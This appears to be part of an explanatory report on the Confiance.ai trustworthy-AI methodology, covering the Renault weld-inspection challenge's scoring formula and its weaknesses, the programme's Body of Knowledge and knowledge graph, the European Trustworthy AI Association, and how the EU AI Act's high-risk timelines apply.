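A good total can also hide a weakness that should rule a system out. For example, the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* specifies that the component must never classify a defective weld as OK, and no amount of explainability compensates for breaking that rule. A team can set minimum thresholds first and score only the systems that pass. The threshold for this rule has to be a number, because no finite test can prove that a model never misses a defect. Even a model that misses none of 100 defective test welds could have a true miss rate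 of around 3%.

The combined score reflects how well a system satisfies one set of preferences, and it is most useful for comparing systems under the same preferences. Mattioli and colleagues do not regard it as a measurement in the strict sense, because measuring something means comparing it with a reference quantity of the same kind, and no such reference exists for trustworthiness. Thales repeated the point in 2026, adding that trustworthiness has no units. A system with a score of 0.8 is therefore not twice as trustworthy as one with 0.4.

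### The Welding Quality Detection Challenge

The 2025 public competition on Renault's welds used a scoring method of this kind. IRT SystemX organised it with Renault's support (IRT SystemX, *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai*, 2025). According to the European Trustworthy AI Association, the industrial sponsor chooses the attributes and metrics in these competitions, so the score reflects the manufacturer's preferences.

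*Dataset Description* reports 22,753 images, 98 fewer than the original announcement. They are all real photographs, and either experts or line operators labelled them. Renault's full collection is about five times larger and covers 12 seams instead of three. In that collection, 1.4% of images show a defect, compared with about 2.2% in the competition.

The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* sets out six attributes. The organisers computed several metrics for each, converted them to a common scale and took a weighted sum:

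| Attribute | Weight | What the organisers tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 0.30 | Cost of errors, quality of classification and speed |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Classification of blurred, darker, brighter, rotated and shifted images |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | Recognition of images outside the ODD |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Whether the component's probabilities match its real error rates |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | Classification of weld types absent from the training data |
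| Drift handling | 0.05 | Classification and detection as images gradually get worse |

The final score leaves out explainability, which was in the announcement, and human control, so it covers only part of what the programme means by trustworthiness. The six attributes also overlap, so a better classifier gains points on performance, robustness, generalisation and drift at once, and a weighted sum does not correct for this.

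The cost of errors comes from a table of penalties, which the organisers then adjusted for how critical each seam is:

| True state of the weld | Answer OK | Answer KO | Answer UNKNOWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |
| Sound | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |

A missed defect costs as much as 100 false alarms. The answer with the lowest expected cost is OK when the probability of a defect is below about 0.7%, UNKNOWN between 0.7% and 41%, and KO above that. Since 2.2% of the images show defects, a component that could extract no information from the images should always answer UNKNOWN. Always answering OK would cost more than three times as much.

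A later study, *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images*, builds this reasoning into the component. Its model outputs "uncertain" when confidence is low, and a cost calculation keeps it from doing so too often. On a real welding dataset, the method consistently avoided catastrophic failures, though it did not perform best in every setting.

The penalty of 3,000 is severe but can still be offset, whereas Renault's own requirement is absolute. The final formula has no minimum threshold either. A component with zero for performance and full marks for everything else would score 70 out of 100, although the overlap between attributes makes that combination very unlikely.

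The robustness tests do not quite match the ODD. The organisers rotated images by up to 30 degrees, three times the tilt the ODD permits, so a component that followed the rules and answered UNKNOWN at 20 degrees could lose robustness points. They shifted images by at most 20 pixels in each direction, although the ODD allows about 100.

In June 2025 the organisers revised the formula after feedback from the warm-up phase. They replaced precision with the F1 score as the main metric for performance and robustness, so that missed cases count as well as false alarms. They also rescaled the attributes against artificial reference solutions. A solution that always answers UNKNOWN now scores about 10 points, and one with roughly 3% errors scores about 90.

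The association reports that the aggregate score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. On the revised scale, 30 is not far above the score of the always-UNKNOWN solution, and 85 is just below that of a solution the organisers call good. Participants clearly got better at the task, as measured by the organisers' scoring.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from recognising defects better. *How to build your AI component* told participants that two optional outputs, probabilities and a score for images outside the ODD, would raise their results significantly. Adding them can raise the total score without changing any classification. Participants also saw their scores during development, so they could overfit their components to the evaluation images, and only new images would reveal this. The association does not date the scores of 30 and 85, so they may come from different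 versions of the formula.

Renault also cannot tell from a total score of 85 how many bad welds would get through, or how many photographs its operators could stop checking. Even an error rate of 3% across the whole dataset would be about 680 images, more than all the defective welds in it.

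## Finding guidance in the Body of Knowledge and checking that it is current

Engineers can look up the programme's definitions, activities and test procedures in its Body of Knowledge. Mattioli and colleagues define a body of knowledge as structured knowledge that members of a discipline use in their work. They compare the programme's Body of Knowledge with SWEBOK, the guide to the software engineering body of knowledge. SWEBOK divides software engineering into areas such as requirements, design, construction and testing. It sets out what practitioners generally accept in each area and refers readers to other literature for detail.

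The programme wanted something similar for machine learning (ML) because experienced engineers are scarce and newcomers often have nobody to learn from. The work is also split among specialists in data, algorithms, software, systems, safety and cybersecurity. With a shared reference, a safety engineer who has never trained a model can read what the ML engineer on the same project is supposed to deliver. Mattioli and colleagues also see the reference as a basis for training courses and professional qualifications.

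On the Body of Knowledge website, an engineer can find definitions of terms, the methodology's activities, the roles responsible for them, and the related standards, metrics and guidelines. In March 2024, IRT SystemX said the programme's open-source components were also available there.

### Looking up robustness

Suppose an engineer has to show that the weld-inspection system is robust to blurred photographs. The engineer opens the activity for evaluating an ML model, goes to robustness, and finds two phases, testing and then formal verification. Each phase has a process diagram and a written description.

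The first task in the testing phase is to choose a tool. Mattioli and colleagues list the criteria, which are easy to fill in for the weld inspector, with one exception:

| Criterion | Weld inspector |
| --- | --- |
| Type of model | Image classifier |
| Type of data | Photographs |
| Disturbance and its strength | Blur, strength not specified |
| Target level of robustness | For example, a loss of at most two percentage points |

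AIMOS would be a candidate, since it can imitate poor focus. Some tools only alter the data, so the engineer may need a second tool to run the model on the altered data. The engineer also has to get the missing blur strength from the system engineers before testing.

### From documents to a knowledge graph

The builders first chose their sources: standards and drafts, research projects, scientific papers, and work by bodies such as the EU's expert group on AI. They took most definitions from this literature and wrote new ones where existing ones did not suit ML engineering. They based the classification of terms on a draft of ISO/IEC 5338, the standard for AI life cycles, and took some definitions from the unfinished aviation standard. Both documents now have newer versions, so anyone quoting a definition in a certification document should compare it with the current text.

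The next step is to extract concepts and relations from the texts and write them as triples, which are statements made of a subject, a predicate and an object. In the 2024 paper's example, the subject is "Data Engineering", the predicate is "is an activity" and the object is "MLOps". MLOps is the practice of deploying and maintaining ML models, so the triple means that data engineering is an activity within MLOps. Triples that share a term form a knowledge graph, in which the concepts are points and the relations are labelled lines between them.

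A user can query the graph by giving a triple with one part left blank. Asking for everything that "is an activity" of MLOps returns data engineering and any other activity with that relation, including those a word search would miss because their descriptions never mention MLOps. Software called a reasoner can also derive facts that nobody entered. If blur testing is part of robustness evaluation, and robustness evaluation is part of model evaluation, the reasoner can derive that blur testing is part of model evaluation, provided the builders have defined "is part of" as a relation that carries over in this way.

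For this to work, the builders first have to merge items that mean the same thing. Mattioli and colleagues give "accuracy" and "machine learning accuracy" as an example. Merging these two is right only if both refer to a model's share of correct answers. But a data engineer may use "accuracy" to mean how well the labels match the real welds, and a system engineer may use it to mean how often the whole inspection station, including the operator, makes the right decision.

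These figures can differ on the same production line. If a model agrees with 99% of the labels but 2% of the labels are wrong, it could be right about as few as 97% of the welds. If the builders merged all three meanings, someone could mistake a figure about the labels for evidence about the finished system.

Mattioli and colleagues suggest combining whole graphs with a maximal join, which overlays two graphs on the largest part they have in common. If one source links robustness evaluation to a test dataset and another links it to a report, the joined graph links it to both.

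### Quality checks and what existed in 2024

Mattioli and colleagues name four checks for a body of knowledge:

| Check | What the builders ask | A possible failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy | Does one item repeat another, or is it a special case of it? | Separate entries for "blur test" and "blurring test" |
| Consistency | Do items conflict, or does the outcome depend on the order in which someone applies them? | Two activities that each need the other's output first |
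| Minimality | Could a smaller set express the same knowledge? | An entry for a fact that the reasoner can already derive |
| Completeness | Does the set cover every possible case? | A guide to choosing tools that leaves out time series |

Completeness is probably the hardest to establish, because new ML techniques keep appearing and nobody has a full list of cases to check against. Data scientists, software and system engineers, and safety and cybersecurity specialists also reviewed the content for quality and fit with the methodology. Mattioli and colleagues do not report how many reviewers took part, what they changed, or the results of the four checks.

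The paper describes both finished and possible work. The programme had classified the terms, documented the activities and roles, and built the website and a first version of an ontology, a formal model of the concepts and their relations. Users could select an activity and read the knowledge attached to it.

Searching for documents by comparing the graphs extracted from them was still an aim. This is computationally hard and can become impractically slow as the graphs grow. Mattioli and colleagues also discuss using large language models to extract triples, but they cite other groups' research and do not describe doing it themselves.

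They acknowledge that the value of the whole collection depends on how easily users can get answers from it, but they report no trial with engineers. A simple trial would ask two groups to plan the same robustness test and let only one use the site. Without such a trial, the main evidence that the Body of Knowledge is useful is its reviewers' opinion.

### Who maintains it

After the programme closed, Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and IRT SystemX led a one-year incubation project with support from France 2030. It ended with the founding of the European Trustworthy AI Association in Brussels in September 2025. Some older documents call it the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, as does ActuIA's *Confiance.ai*, a news report on the plans.

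According to the European Trustworthy AI Association, the partners delivered about 30 open-source product releases in four quarterly rounds during the incubation year. The portfolio has 50 tools, so at least about 20 had no release that year.

More than 30 organisations had joined the association by November 2025, including research laboratories in eight countries, and companies in defence, certification and education. Members share the cost of maintenance, and the association plans releases around the needs of their engineers, so a tool that no member uses may get little attention. For 2026 the association planned to recruit more members, add their material, support users and contribute to standards. These plans don't show whether a given guideline has changed, so a team should look for the date and version of each item it uses.

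In 2024 the Body of Knowledge was on a subdomain of the programme's website, but the association now has a separate site. A team with an old bookmark should ask the association whether that copy is still maintained.

Licences also vary, and the association describes its own only as "open source". Some open-source licences let a company build the code into a closed product, while others require it to publish its changes if it distributes the result. The documents can have stricter terms than the tools. The programme's closing white paper is under full copyright, and the licence of the 2024 paper on the Body of Knowledge prohibits commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions. A company should check the licence of each item before copying it into a product or an internal manual.

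### Use by other projects

AI4CCAM, a European Commission project on connected and automated vehicles, drew on Confiance.ai's work before the methodology's public release. Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023) describes how the project divided development into phases and chose trustworthiness properties for each one. The main properties came from EU guidelines, and the project offered Confiance.ai's full list as a supplement when more were needed. It planned to try its own methodology first on a driver-assistance system that perceives trajectories. The project reused Confiance.ai's vocabulary of trustworthiness, which is easier to transfer than the full sequence of engineering activities.

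The methods are also used in teaching and consulting. ActuIA lists a specialised master's degree from CentraleSupélec Exed and IRT SystemX, compliance tools from Airbus Protect, and services from Sopra Steria. Most of these organisations helped to create the methodology, so their offerings are weak evidence of demand from outsiders.

### Language models and agents

The programme left generative AI aside, though *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* gives image generation and one language-processing case as work whose results carry over. Much of the guidance is still hard to apply to a large language model. The weld inspector gives one of three answers and each photograph has a correct label, so an engineer can count how many answers change when the image is blurred. A language model can answer the same question correctly in many wordings, and two runs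 may produce different texts.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, add the risk of harmful actions. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that harm from generative systems can emerge from complex interactions between prompts and tools, which a single score would not capture. They recommend families of tests, including attempts by an independent team to provoke failures. For agents, they also want logs of every tool used, with its settings and outputs, so investigators can work out what went wrong.

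b2match's company directory entry, *European Trustworthy AI Association*, says that the association's updates address generative AI but gives no details. The clearest plan is the CSIA project at IRT SystemX, whose partners intend to test their methods on about ten cases. These include a chatbot for questions about historical flight data, a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures, and a system that plans shipping routes with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

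The planned tools include ones for describing operating conditions, defining a system's intended purpose and anonymising data. None of the tools IRT SystemX names is specific to language models, and none of the three cases is a language-model agent. The project should run until about mid-2030. A team that wants to put an agent into a critical system now can reuse the general sequence of specification, evaluation and monitoring, but will need to find most of its test methods elsewhere.

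### The EU AI Act

Following the whole Confiance.ai methodology does not give a company a "presumption of conformity" with the EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. This legal status comes from using harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a company using such a standard must still comply with the law but no longer has to justify each part of its own approach.

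Few such standards exist. The European Commission asked the standards bodies for them in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first appeared in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The others were still in development, so following ISO/IEC 5338, with which the methodology is aligned, gives no presumption of conformity either.

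The delay is one reason why the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It did so through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic and electricity supply |
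| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws cover |

Even recent guidance can give the old dates. IRT SystemX's announcement of CSIA, published a month before the amendment took effect, gives 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment also changed the EU's aviation safety and machinery regulations, so makers of aircraft and factory machines have to check those too.

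A team must also find out whether its system is legally high-risk. Confiance.ai counts a system as critical if its failure could cause severe economic damage, but economic damage alone does not put a system in either of the Act's high-risk groups.

For systems that are high-risk, the methodology can still supply evidence. Mattioli and colleagues state that using it does not guarantee compliance but may help to justify it. Much of what Bisconti and Galisai expect standards to require has a counterpart in the methodology:

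| Evidence a company would need | Closest output of the methodology |
| --- | --- |
| Intended purpose and operating conditions | System requirements and operational design domain |
| Documentation of the data | Data requirements and records of how the samples cover the domain |
| Test datasets, metrics and results | Evaluation and robustness reports |
| An argument that links claims to evidence | Assurance case |
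| A plan for monitoring after release | Checks for inputs outside the domain, with alerts and backups |

The company would still have to map each piece of evidence to the legal provision it supports. It would also have to state the uncertainty in its results, which matters for the weld inspector because there are so few defective welds to test on.

Harmonised standards will leave some questions open when they arrive. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can specify how to test a system but cannot set error limits that make sense in every industry. The acceptable share of missed welds would have to come from a car-industry standard or from Renault's own safety analysis.
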